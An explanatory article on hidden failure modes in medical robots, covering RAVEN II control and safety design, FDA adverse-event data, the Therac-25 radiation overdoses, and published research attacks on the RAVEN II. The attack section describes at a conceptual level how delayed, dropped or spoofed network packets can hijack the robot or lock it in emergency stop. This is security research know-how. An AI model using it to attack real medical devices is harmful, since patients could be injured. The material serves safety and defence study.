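# Hidden failure modes in medical robots: malware, misread images, and the verification of safe behaviour

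## How a surgical robot is controlled and how its safety can fail

A surgical robot is a machine that moves instruments in or on a patient's body under computer control. The best known is the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console some distance from the operating table and steers instruments that enter the body through small incisions. Engineers call this teleoperation. It quickly became routine. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) estimate that surgeons performed over 1.74 million robotic procedures in the United States between 2007 and 2013, 86% of them in gynaecology and urology.

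Every surgical robot contains an embedded system, a computer built into a machine to control it, usually under strict time limits. The software and electronics that turn a surgeon's intention into motor commands form the controller. A controller can pass its tests and work for years but still contain a hidden failure mode, a way of going wrong that ordinary use never triggers. How the controller works determines where a hidden failure mode can occur and which safeguard should catch it.

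### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

The RAVEN II is a convenient example because its designers published its software and much of its construction. *Raven* (Li, Hannaford and Rosen, 2019) describes it as an open research platform used at 18 institutes. It is a laboratory machine, not a clinical product, but Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues reviewed public documents on commercial and research robots and judged its control and safety mechanisms typical (*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, 2016).

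Suppose the surgeon presses the foot pedal and moves her right hand slightly to the left. The console sends the movement over a network as a small packet of data, which holds the desired position and orientation of the tool, the state of the pedal and the control mode. An ordinary PC receives it. That single PC drives both arms through two USB interface boards, according to *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015). It runs a version of Linux adapted to tasks with hard deadlines. One strand of the control program receives packets and another handles the status display, while a third calculates movements. This third strand repeats its whole task 1,000 times a second, so each cycle has one millisecond, in which the following happens:

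1. Sensors on the motors, called encoders, report how far each motor has turned. From these readings the software calculates where the end effector, the working tip of the arm, is now (forward kinematics).
2. The software adds the surgeon's small movement to obtain the position where the tip should be.
3. It works backwards from that position to the joint angles, and then the motor positions, that would put the tip there (inverse kinematics).
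4. It calculates how hard each motor must turn to get there.
5. It checks the resulting commands against a limit and sends them to the interface boards, which convert them into electrical signals for the motor controllers.

The calculation in step 4 uses a standard method, the PID controller. If *e* is the difference between the desired and the measured position of a motor, then

torque = K₁ · *e* + K₂ · ∫*e* d*t* + K₃ · d*e*/d*t*

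The first term responds to the present error, the second to error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ weight the terms. The motors then pull cables, the cables move the joints, and a millisecond later the encoders take new readings.

A camera sends video of the operation back to the console, where the surgeon sees the result and adjusts her hand. This outer loop is far slower than the controller's own loop. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to something seen, or about two hundred controller cycles, so a movement that goes wrong within a few cycles is over before the surgeon can respond.

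No sensor in the control chain measures the position of the instrument's tip, so the software calculates it from the motors. A slack or broken cable can make that calculation wrong. The da Vinci has a second position sensor for its joints and stops when the two readings differ by more than a set tolerance. Codes for this mismatch come first in the list of system errors that Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues extracted from FDA reports.

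### The safety layers and where they run

The RAVEN II is always in one of four states: emergency stop, initialisation, pedal up or pedal down. The instruments follow the console only in the pedal-down state. Two computers, the control PC and a separate safety processor, track the state and synchronise it every millisecond. The safety processor is a programmable logic controller, a type of computer used to run factory machinery. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes how the two computers divide the work.

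| Safeguard | Function | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start button | Keeps the robot in emergency stop until someone presses it | Safety processor |
| Foot pedal | On release, disconnects the console from the arms and applies the brakes | The signal passes through the control PC; the safety processor applies the brakes |
| Command limit | Compares the current intended for each motor with a fixed maximum | Control PC |
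| Watchdog | Stops the robot when a regular "alive" signal ceases | The control PC produces the signal; the safety processor times it |
| Brakes | Hold the joints whenever brake power is off | Safety processor |
| Emergency stop button | Stops the robot at once | Both |

The separation is less complete than the table suggests. When the command limit catches an excessive current, the control PC stops sending its alive signal, and the safety processor then locks the robot. This protection depends on the PC detecting the excessive current. Alemzadeh and colleagues' hazard analysis found that the safety processor received no feedback from the motor controllers or the brakes, and that no hardware outside the PC checked motor commands. If the PC sends a regular alive signal and a dangerous command in the same millisecond, nothing triggers the safety processor to lock the robot. Li and colleagues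 write that the separate hardware guarantees that software failures are reliably caught. That is plausible for a program that crashes or stops sending signals, but much less so for one that keeps running and sends wrong commands.

The command limit has two weaknesses. First, the software applies the limit in its last calculation, but the command must still pass through the operating system and the interface board before a motor turns. If the command changes between being checked and being carried out, an interval called the check-to-use gap, it escapes the check. Second, the limit applies to electric current, whereas a patient's injury depends on where the tip goes.

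### Why stopping is not always safe

All these safeguards respond by turning the motors off and the brakes on. This is the robot's safe state, the condition it enters when something is wrong. Stopping this way is usually safe for a factory arm, but a surgical instrument may be gripping tissue inside a patient when the brakes lock, and the operation still has to be finished.

The hazard analysis by Alemzadeh and colleagues lists a robot becoming unavailable or unresponsive during a procedure as a separate hazard from unintended movement and collision. In one incident they cite, about three and a half hours into a pancreas operation, the robot repeatedly reported a non-recoverable communication error. The surgeon could no longer control the arms, and the team converted to open surgery. This is the accepted response, but the team must first extract the instruments, and surgeons who cannot feel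 what a stuck instrument is holding may tear tissue when removing it.

In their 14-year study of failures reported to the FDA, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues found that 330 of 536 reports of system errors involved such a conversion to another technique, 231 a restart and 133 a postponed operation; some involved more than one. An unnecessary stop is therefore a hazard too, so a designer who makes a safeguard more sensitive reduces one hazard but increases another.

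### Three sources of hidden failure

An accidental software fault is a programmer's mistake that nobody noticed. It can be in a calculation, in the timing between parts of a program that run in parallel, or in the handling of an input that no tester tried. It appears whenever the right combination of conditions occurs, even without an attacker.

A malicious change is made on purpose, usually with malware, which is software installed to make a system act against its owner's wishes. A virus is malware that copies itself. Unlike someone who causes an accident, an attacker can choose when the change happens and design it to pass the checks, as experiments on the RAVEN II have demonstrated. An owner can learn little about such a change from testing, because the testers may have examined the system before the change or while the malware was inactive.

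When perception fails, the controller may still work correctly, but the robot or the navigation system that guides it has wrong information about the patient. It may mistake one tissue for another, or its registration (the alignment of a medical image with the patient's body) may be off. The robot then moves smoothly and accurately to the wrong place.

Accidents and attacks can look identical from outside. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) assumes that faults, attacks and human errors all appear as errors in the same motion variables, such as the tip's position or the gripper's angle. One detector can therefore help stop bad movements from several causes, but an investigator will find it harder to tell afterwards which cause was responsible. Wrong perception makes both tasks harder, because the motion variables may look entirely normal.

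### One rule, three uses

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do and must never do. "The robot must move safely" is too vague to be one, because different engineers would test it in different ways. In their work on targeted attacks, Alemzadeh and colleagues consulted expert surgeons and arrived at a testable rule that the tip must not jump more than 1 mm within 1 to 2 milliseconds. If *p*(*k*) is the position of the tip at cycle *k*, neither the distance from *p*(*k*) to *p*(*k*+1) nor the distance from *p*(*k*) to *p*(*k*+2) may exceed 1 mm. Sustained movement breaks the rule only above half a metre per second, which is very fast for an instrument inside a body. Because the rule is precise, its gaps are easier to see. A tip that drifts by 0.1 mm in every cycle never violates it, yet after 50 cycles it has moved 5 mm. A robot with its brakes locked also obeys the rule,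 so the specification needs a second rule requiring the robot to remain available. The rule also doesn't take into account which tissue lies under the blade.

Verification means showing, by test, analysis or proof, that a system meets its specification. To test the one-millimetre rule, an engineer can replay recorded surgical movements and measure the largest jump of the tip, but this gives evidence only about those movements. She can also use fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a value inside the system, to check whether the tip still obeys the rule. A proof covers every state that a mathematical model of the robot can reach, but it holds for the real machine only as far as the model matches it. Comparing the machine with its documents can also reveal discrepancies. The original RAVEN specification required the safety processor to monitor the motors and brakes through feedback,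 but Alemzadeh and colleagues found in their hazard analysis that the robot as built had no such monitoring.

A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates and warns or intervenes when its behaviour looks unsafe. For the one-millimetre rule, it would take each motor command before it reaches the motors, use a model of the arm to predict where the tip will be one cycle later, and block the command if the predicted jump is too large. This addresses the weakness of the limit on motor current, which checks the electricity rather than the movement. However, the prediction must finish within the same millisecond as the rest of the control cycle, and the monitor must check each command after the last point where it can change, or the check-to-use gap remains open. Every model is also slightly wrong and every sensor noisy, so the monitor has a detection floor, which is the smallest deviation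 it can distinguish from normal operation. If the alarm threshold is below this floor, the monitor will stop healthy robots during surgery.

### What the FDA's reports record

The main public record of problems with surgical robots in the United States is MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports. Each report describes an incident in which a device may have caused or contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must file these reports, while doctors and patients can file them voluntarily, as *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains.

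Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues collected every report on surgical robots from January 2000 to December 2013, extracted the details with language-processing software and reviewed the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports. Of these, 8,061 concerned malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, and the rest carried another label or none. From 2007 on, injuries and deaths together ran at about 83 per 100,000 procedures, with no clear trend. The malfunctions fell into these groups, which overlap:

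| Malfunction | Reports | With injury | With death | Converted to another technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing, damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Video and imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |
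| Other | 5,026 | 31 | 1 | 41 |

Most of this is ordinary wear and breakage. The reports of unintended operation are the most relevant to the one-millimetre rule, and a few describe exactly what it forbids. During a coronary bypass reported in 2010, an instrument felt stuck, then jumped forward and punctured the patient's artery, and the manufacturer replaced a component of the arm. In another heart or chest operation, reported in 2012, an arm jumped and its forceps cut the mammary artery. Neither summary establishes why the arm moved. Of the 1,078 reports of unintended operation, 400 mention broken parts, which account for some of the cases, but the other 678 were not necessarily caused by software faults.

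Such data have considerable limits. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports, and many incidents never reach the database, so the study treats its figures as lower bounds. Of the 86 deaths reported up to 2012, 27 had no stated cause. The number of reports per procedure roughly doubled in 2013, but this may partly reflect greater reporting, because the manufacturer had changed its reporting practice in 2012, and FDA warnings and press coverage followed in early 2013. The death counts also include deaths that the robot may not have caused. Heart, chest, head and neck surgery had 52 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures, against 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The study tentatively attributes this gap to harder operations and less practice with the robot. The data are even weaker for hidden failures, because a hospital that never suspects malware will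 not report it.

No newer study of the same breadth has replaced the 14-year study. A legal review of July 2026, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still treats it as the most comprehensive source. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 da Vinci reports from 2013 to 2023, 2,084 of which involved harm to the patient, but its purpose was to train a program that sorts reports. Its set of reports cannot be complete, because the 14-year study has over 5,000 for 2013 alone. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports from 2017 to 2021 on robots that assist in hip replacement. Hardware failure during surgery made up 55.7% of the events it describes.

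### Robots that surgeons drive and robots that carry out a plan

Almost all of these reports concern machines in which a surgeon directs every movement. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened nearly 38,000 FDA records and identified 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They graded each robot's autonomy on a five-level scale. Forty-two, including the da Vinci, were at level 1, where the surgeon is in continuous control. Four were at level 2, where the robot performs a preprogrammed action for one task. The AquaBeam, for example, removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon has completed a treatment map. Three were at level 3, where the robot also generates a plan for the individual patient. None were at level 4 or at level 5, where the robot would need no surgeon.

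Sources disagree on some of the grades. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, agrees that most robotic surgery is still level 1, but it puts bone-milling robots at level 4, along with laser eye surgery and radiosurgery, while Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3. Knowing who does what is more informative than the grade. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, separates four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. With a da Vinci, the surgeon does everything except the mechanical execution. With the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot for knee and hip implants, planning software proposes the cuts, the surgeon approves the plan, and the robot makes the cuts while the surgeon monitors them.

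Both teleoperated robots and robots that execute their own movements are in clinical use in 2026, and teleoperation still dominates surgery on soft tissue. The newest systems are also surgeon-driven. Medtronic and CMR Surgical obtained FDA clearances in December 2025, according to MedTech Dive's *5 robotic surgery trends to watch in 2026* (2026), and BioWorld reported the authorisation of Johnson & Johnson's Ottava in July 2026. Robots that execute their own movements work mostly on targets that hold still or that staff can fix in place, such as bone, an eye or a skull. The ARTAS hair-transplant robot is a partial exception. Its maker advertises that it tracks each follicle and adjusts for the patient's movement with the help of machine learning, but Lee and colleagues did not find this capability in its FDA summary. Robots that choose their cuts in soft tissue from camera images, like the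 one that has removed gallbladders from pig organs, are still limited to the laboratory.

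## The Therac-25: lethal software faults without an attacker

A radiotherapy machine, like a bone-milling robot, carries out a plan. An operator enters a prescription, and a computer positions the equipment and turns a beam of radiation on and off. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Nobody had tampered with it. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, correspondence and government files. They could not obtain the manufacturer's internal records on software development, so their account is more reliable about what the machine did than about how it came to be built that way.

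### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to destroy tumours. It treated shallow tissue with the electron beam itself, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tissue, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, and a filter evened out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbed much of that beam, so X-ray treatment needed an electron current about 100 times greater than electron treatment did. This current was safe only while the target and the filter stood between the electron beam and the patient.

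A turntable carried the equipment for both kinds of treatment. It also had a third position, the field-light position, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. The designers expected no beam in that position and put no dose detector there. The main hazard was a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

The manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company. Their computers were added for convenience to hardware that could work without them, and both machines kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from turning on unless conditions are right. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and chose not to duplicate all of these interlocks, so software performed many of the safety checks instead. One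 programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s.

The table gives the estimated doses in rads, the unit used at the time. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, and a whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half of those exposed.

| Accident | Estimated dose | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
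| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | No figure | Chronic ulcer, skin grafts, minor disability | Unknown |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose after five months | Edit race |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000, from a re-creation | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Edit race |
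| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications from the overdose | Counter |

The doses are rough. When clinics simulated the faults, the results varied enormously from one machine to another.

### The race between the operator and the magnets

The Therac-25 program ran several tasks in parallel. The tasks shared variables in memory, but the program did not properly coordinate when each task read or changed them. This can cause race conditions, faults in which the result depends on which task acts first.

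At the cancer centre in Tyler on 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray where the prescription called for "e", for electron. It was a common slip, because most treatments used X-rays, and she corrected it quickly. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's own description to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

1. The operator filled in the screen and reached the command line at the bottom. The keyboard task stored the treatment mode and energy in a two-byte variable and marked data entry as complete.
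2. The data-entry task read one of the two bytes, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e", pressed the return key through the remaining fields and was back at the command line before the eight seconds were over.
4. A separate task read the other byte, which now specified electrons, and set the turntable accordingly.
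5. The data-entry task should have detected the edit and started again. But it set the magnets one after another, with a short delay for each, and looked for edits only while a certain flag was on. The delay routine switched this flag off at the end of its first run, so the task missed any later edit.
6. Once the magnets were ready, the program checked whether data entry was complete. The marker recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, so the program went on to the next phase.

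The machine's beam was now set for X-rays while its turntable was positioned for electrons. The software apparently did not check for this combination. The fault was an accidental form of the check-to-use gap, because the prescription changed after the program had read it.

The screen displayed the corrected prescription and the words "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading of 6 units, although she had requested 202. The beam had overloaded the dose detectors, which then gave a falsely low reading. She pressed "P" for proceed, as she usually did after an apparent underdose. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back, was getting up to find help when the second beam struck him. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken.

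### The counter that returned to zero

The accident at Yakima in January 1987 had a different cause. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position. During this preparation the program repeatedly ran a set-up routine that added 1 to a shared variable on each pass. A second task checked the turntable's position only if this variable was not zero.

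The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255. If it starts at zero, its value after pass *n* is the remainder when *n* is divided by 256:

| Pass | Value | Position check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Performed |
| 255 | 255 | Performed |
| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
| 257 | 1 | Performed |
| 512 | 0 | Skipped |

The routine ran several hundred times during a set-up, so the program could easily skip the check once or twice, usually without harm. According to Leveson and Turner, the overdose happened because the operator gave the "set" command at the exact moment the variable returned to zero. If operators press the button at random, the chance is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. Assuming one pass each time, the danger lasted a tenth of a second and came back every 25.6 seconds.

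The machine skipped the check and fired its full 25-million-volt beam with no target in place and no magnets to spread it. The beam hit the mirror and scattered onto the patient's chest. The console showed no dose for this exposure, the machine paused, and the operator pressed "P". The patient should have received a total of 86 rads.

The variable only had to be nonzero, so AECL changed the routine to set it to a fixed nonzero value on every pass instead of adding 1. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton accident a year and a half earlier, which AECL had attributed to a faulty switch.

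### Why the faults stayed hidden

The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25, but nobody had recognised it as a danger. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class began, and then not at all for months. After the Tyler accidents, the university's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the pattern to the students' unusual ways of editing the screen. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and prevented it from turning on, so years of use had produced blown fuses but no injuries. Because the hardware had prevented injuries, their absence was not evidence that the software was safe. AECL reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked most of that protection.

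The error messages were frequent and uninformative. Many consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant the dose had been either too high or too low. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After most malfunctions, the operator could resume treatment with a single keystroke, up to five times in a row. In Hamilton, the operator used all five attempts, and the display read "no dose" after each one. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

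AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 could not have revealed either fault. It was a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained. For the computer, the analysis covered only hardware failures and random disturbances. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure. For comparison, the counter fault disabled the position check on one pass in every 256.

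AECL announced another unsupported number after the Hamilton accident. It modified the turntable switches and said that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000, even though it could not establish the cause of the accident. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn three months later, the hospital's physicist relied on that figure to rule out a machine fault, and the staff investigated her heating pad instead.

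AECL's engineers also struggled to reproduce the accidents. After the first overdose at Tyler, they spent a day testing the machine, could not produce Malfunction 54 and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the centre returned the machine to service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce the message, and found that it depended on how fast the operator edited. He needed practice to type fast enough. The next day an AECL engineer reported that he could not reproduce the error, and he succeeded only after Hager told him to type faster.

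Each hospital had to deal with its accidents largely alone. In February 1986, AECL told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although AECL already knew about Hamilton. Hager said he received the same assurance in March. US rules at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report such incidents.

### Would more testing have prevented the accidents?

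Leveson and Turner conclude that AECL did little testing of the software on its own and relied mostly on tests of the whole machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but when they pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. A test that called the set-up routine 256 times and inspected the variable would have exposed the counter fault within seconds. Someone reading the code carefully might have found the fault without running the program.

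The editing fault was harder to find. To trigger it, a tester had to choose the wrong mode, correct it and finish within eight seconds. Testers working carefully from a script are less likely to do this than an operator who has entered hundreds of prescriptions. Miller, in a 1987 paper that Leveson and Turner quote, thought it unlikely that testing would find every error that depends on an operator's action at a precise moment. The machines had run for thousands of hours in factories and hospitals without an accident, but those hours were poor evidence about a sequence of actions that rarely occurs in ordinary use.

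Finding and repairing one fault also revealed little about the next. AECL had already identified the Tyler fault when the counter fault injured the patient at Yakima. The FDA then learned of two more hazards: pressing certain editing keys at the wrong point could start the beam, and the program could replace a very low prescribed dose with a preset value without telling anyone. AECL's revised safety analysis found four hazardous subsystems that its repair plan had not covered. Leveson and Turner write that "there is always another software bug." They recommend that designers treat software as a single component that may fail, and build the machine so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe.

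In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a sensor, independent of the computer, to verify the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation regulator asked for such an interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer requested the sensor again in January 1986. AECL did not install it. A working interlock would very probably have stopped the beam at Yakima a year later, even though nobody yet knew about the counter fault. It would not necessarily have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for the corrected prescription but the beam was wrong. Protecting against that hazard required a circuit that measured the beam itself and shut it off after one excessive pulse.

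AECL planned such a circuit after the Tyler accidents. Its quality assurance manager later claimed that the planned changes, which also included new software, would have prevented the Yakima overdose. It is doubtful that the circuit would have done so, because it took its readings from the dose detectors, and the field-light position had none. The FDA evidently considered the plan insufficient, since in February 1987 it also demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. It asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment until the repairs were complete. The final plan contained more than 20 changes to hardware and software.

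Such interlocks work even if no one knows which bug has put the machine into a dangerous state, but they must be independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, her 2017 retrospective on the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. The RAVEN II's safety processor similarly depends on the control PC.

### What the standards now require

Two international standards now cover much of what AECL neglected. One of them, IEC 62304, sets requirements for developing and maintaining medical software, including software embedded in a machine. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide* lists its main elements as documented requirements, verification, risk management, version control and a procedure for resolving problems. The standard sorts software into classes A, B and C by the harm a failure could cause, with stricter controls for the higher classes. The current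 version combines the 2006 first edition with a 2015 amendment.

A second edition is in preparation, but accounts of its progress conflict. Critical Software, an engineering company, reports that the final draft stage began in May 2026 and expects publication in early to mid 2027. IntuitionLabs, citing German sources from July 2026, reports that the text was still at an earlier committee stage and might not appear until 2029.

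The current edition of ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) describes a risk management process for the whole device, in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and monitors whether the controls work. The process includes software, so a manufacturer could not simply leave out programming errors as AECL did in 1983. The standard also requires the manufacturer to collect and review information after the device is on sale, and act on it. AECL apparently had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents. When the physicist in Marietta telephoned in 1985 to ask whether the Therac-25 could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, the company's engineers took three days to answer that it could not.

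## Attacks on a research surgical robot: the RAVEN II experiments

The Therac-25 injured patients when an operator happened to edit a prescription quickly or press a button at the wrong moment. An attacker does not need to wait for such a coincidence. In three experiments published between 2015 and 2019, American researchers attacked the RAVEN II research robot. The first experiment interfered with messages between the surgeon and the robot, the second put malware inside the controller, and the third added a method for timing the malware's attack. None of the experiments involved a patient. When the University of Washington, where engineers developed the robot, announced the first results, it noted that the robot had no FDA approval.

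### Interfering with the link (2015)

Tamara Bonaci and her colleagues at the University of Washington expected surgeons to one day operate remotely on patients in disaster areas and on battlefields, over public networks whose last stretch might be a wireless link to a drone. They considered this link the most likely point of attack. They excluded attacks on the console or the robot, reasoning that staff would strictly control physical access to both. A later survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), calls their work the first empirical evidence of cyberattacks on teleoperated surgical robots.

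*To Make a Robot Secure* sorts the possible attacks by their effect on the surgeon:

- **Intention modification:** the attacker changes, delays or drops the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot.
- **Intention manipulation:** the commands arrive intact, but the attacker falsifies what the robot sends back, such as the video or the sense of touch, so that the surgeon's reasonable decisions become harmful.
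- **Hijacking:** the robot ignores the surgeon and obeys the attacker.

A surgeon can often notice intention modification, because the robot moves oddly. Intention manipulation is harder to notice, but also harder to carry out, because the robot sends back a great deal of data. After such an attack, a court might have to decide whether the surgeon should have realised that the feedback was false. The team tested intention modification and hijacking, but did not test intention manipulation separately.

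Twenty engineering and computer science students, aged 19 to 28, used the RAVEN II to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. They moved three blocks instead of six, and in only one direction. Another computer on the network delayed, dropped or changed the messages. To support testing students instead of surgeons, the team cites earlier work in which both groups performed about equally well on simple robotic tasks after practice.

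Delay had a large effect. The paper gives these times, in seconds, for three volunteers to finish the task:

| Delay added to each message | Volunteer A | Volunteer B | Volunteer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33 | 65 |
| 100 ms (normal distribution) | 100 | 100 | 137 |
| 0–200 ms (normal) | 118 | 72 | 292 |
| 100–250 ms (normal) | 520 | 87 | 555 |
| 100–500 ms (uniform) | 361 | 154 | 350 |
| 400–600 ms (uniform) | 248 | 620 | 261 |
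| 300–700 ms (uniform) | 632 | 745 | 229 |

According to the paper, delay made the task take five times as long on average. The delayed times in the table average nearly seven times the undelayed average, and they vary so much that they show only that delay slows the task. For instance, the paper says the normally distributed delay of 100 to 250 ms appeared to be the most severe, but two of the three volunteers took longer with 300 to 700 ms. Ten volunteers also rated the difficulty of each task, and their ratings differed between delay and no delay but not between kinds of delay.

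The robot tolerated a good deal of lost data. The console sends each movement as a stream of small increments, so a few missing ones make little difference. When the attacking computer dropped 55% of the packets at random, volunteers could still operate the robot, although they found it hard to grasp the blocks. At 90%, the robot was almost unusable. When the computer dropped packets in groups of 100, or a tenth of a second of data, the robot was generally usable only up to a loss of about 20%, and even then its movements were jerky.

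The team also changed the contents of the commands. A single false packet that opened or closed a gripper strongly affected the task. False positions were the least noticeable change, provided they stayed within the permitted range. When the false positions required movements that were too large or too fast, the robot's safety software cut the motor current and the arms visibly slowed. Of the five volunteers who rated these attacks, one seems not to have noticed them. All five finished the task, and they adapted within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even when the attack completely inverted the arms' movements. Random combinations of changes caused more problems, including dropped blocks, arms outside their workspace and emergency stops.

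This ability to adapt is only mildly reassuring. A second and a half is fast for a person, but the robot runs 1,500 control cycles in that time. Mistakes on a pegboard also do no harm. The volunteers knew that attacks might occur, whereas a surgeon would probably suspect a technical fault first.

A companion study, *Experimental Analysis of Denial-of-Service Attacks on Teleoperated Robotic Systems* (Bonaci, Yan and colleagues, 2015), examined a cruder method called denial of service, in which the attacker floods the link with useless packets until the genuine ones arrive late or not at all. Six students moved blocks onto pegs with no flood, an intermediate flood and a severe one, which the team made as strong as it could without triggering the emergency stop. The average movement time across all the boards they used rose from 4.8 seconds with no flood to 6.5 seconds with the intermediate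 flood and 7.0 seconds with the severe one.

The paper also reports a much more dramatic result, a drop by more than a factor of ten in its "index of performance". This index comes from Fitts' law, which relates the time *T* of a pointing movement to the distance *D* and the width *W* of the target:

*T* = *a* + *b* · log₂(1 + *D*/*W*)

The logarithm expresses the difficulty of the movement in bits. The index is 1/*b*, so it depends only on how steeply the time rises with difficulty. The fitted *b* was close to zero without a flood, at 0.11 seconds per bit, and 1.11 under the severe flood. However, *a* fell from 3.7 to 2.8 seconds. For a task of 3 bits, the fitted lines give 4.1 seconds without a flood and 6.1 seconds with a severe one, so the volunteers took about 50% longer, even though *b* rose tenfold. The team fitted each line to only four combinations of peg and distance, after discarding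 all times more than half a standard deviation above the mean.

### Halting the robot with its own emergency stop

The team could hijack the robot without intercepting the surgeon's commands, because the RAVEN II accepted valid packets from any source. It also ignored packets that appeared older than the last one it had carried out, a sensible rule on a network that sometimes delivers data out of order. But after it had accepted a false packet marked as newer, it discarded the surgeon's real commands as out of date.

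The same weakness let an attacker trigger the robot's emergency stop. The software halts the whole system whenever a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area, so a single false packet commanding such a movement was enough. By sending the packet repeatedly, the team could prevent anyone from resetting the robot, which would make an operation impossible.

The safety mechanism worked as designed when it detected a dangerous command and stopped the robot, but it did not check who had sent the command. A surgeon with instruments inside a patient would face the same result as in the genuine system errors that forced teams to convert to open surgery.

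Adjusting the threshold does not solve this problem, because a more sensitive stop is easier to trigger from outside and a less sensitive one lets more dangerous movements through. *To Make a Robot Secure* describes this conflict between the two uses of the emergency stop but does not resolve it. The most promising solution is to let only the surgeon's console send commands, which removes the attacker's access without changing when the robot stops.

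### What encryption fixes and what it costs

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. Together they would have blocked the false packets and the altered commands. They are easier to set up for remote surgery than for many other systems, because staff at both ends can agree on a secret by telephone.

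To estimate how much memory and processing power encryption would need, the team ran a widely used method, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), on a separate computer between the console and the robot. It used about 3,000 kilobytes of additional memory and did not noticeably increase processor load. The length of the key made no significant difference. An ordinary PC can easily handle this. But the team did not run the encryption on the robot's own computer, and they did not report how much delay it added, although delay had caused the volunteers a lot of trouble.

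The paper also suggests that verifying a checksum, a number calculated from a packet's contents, would have prevented the altered commands. This is doubtful, because an ordinary checksum reveals accidental damage but involves no secret, so an attacker who changes a packet can calculate a new checksum.

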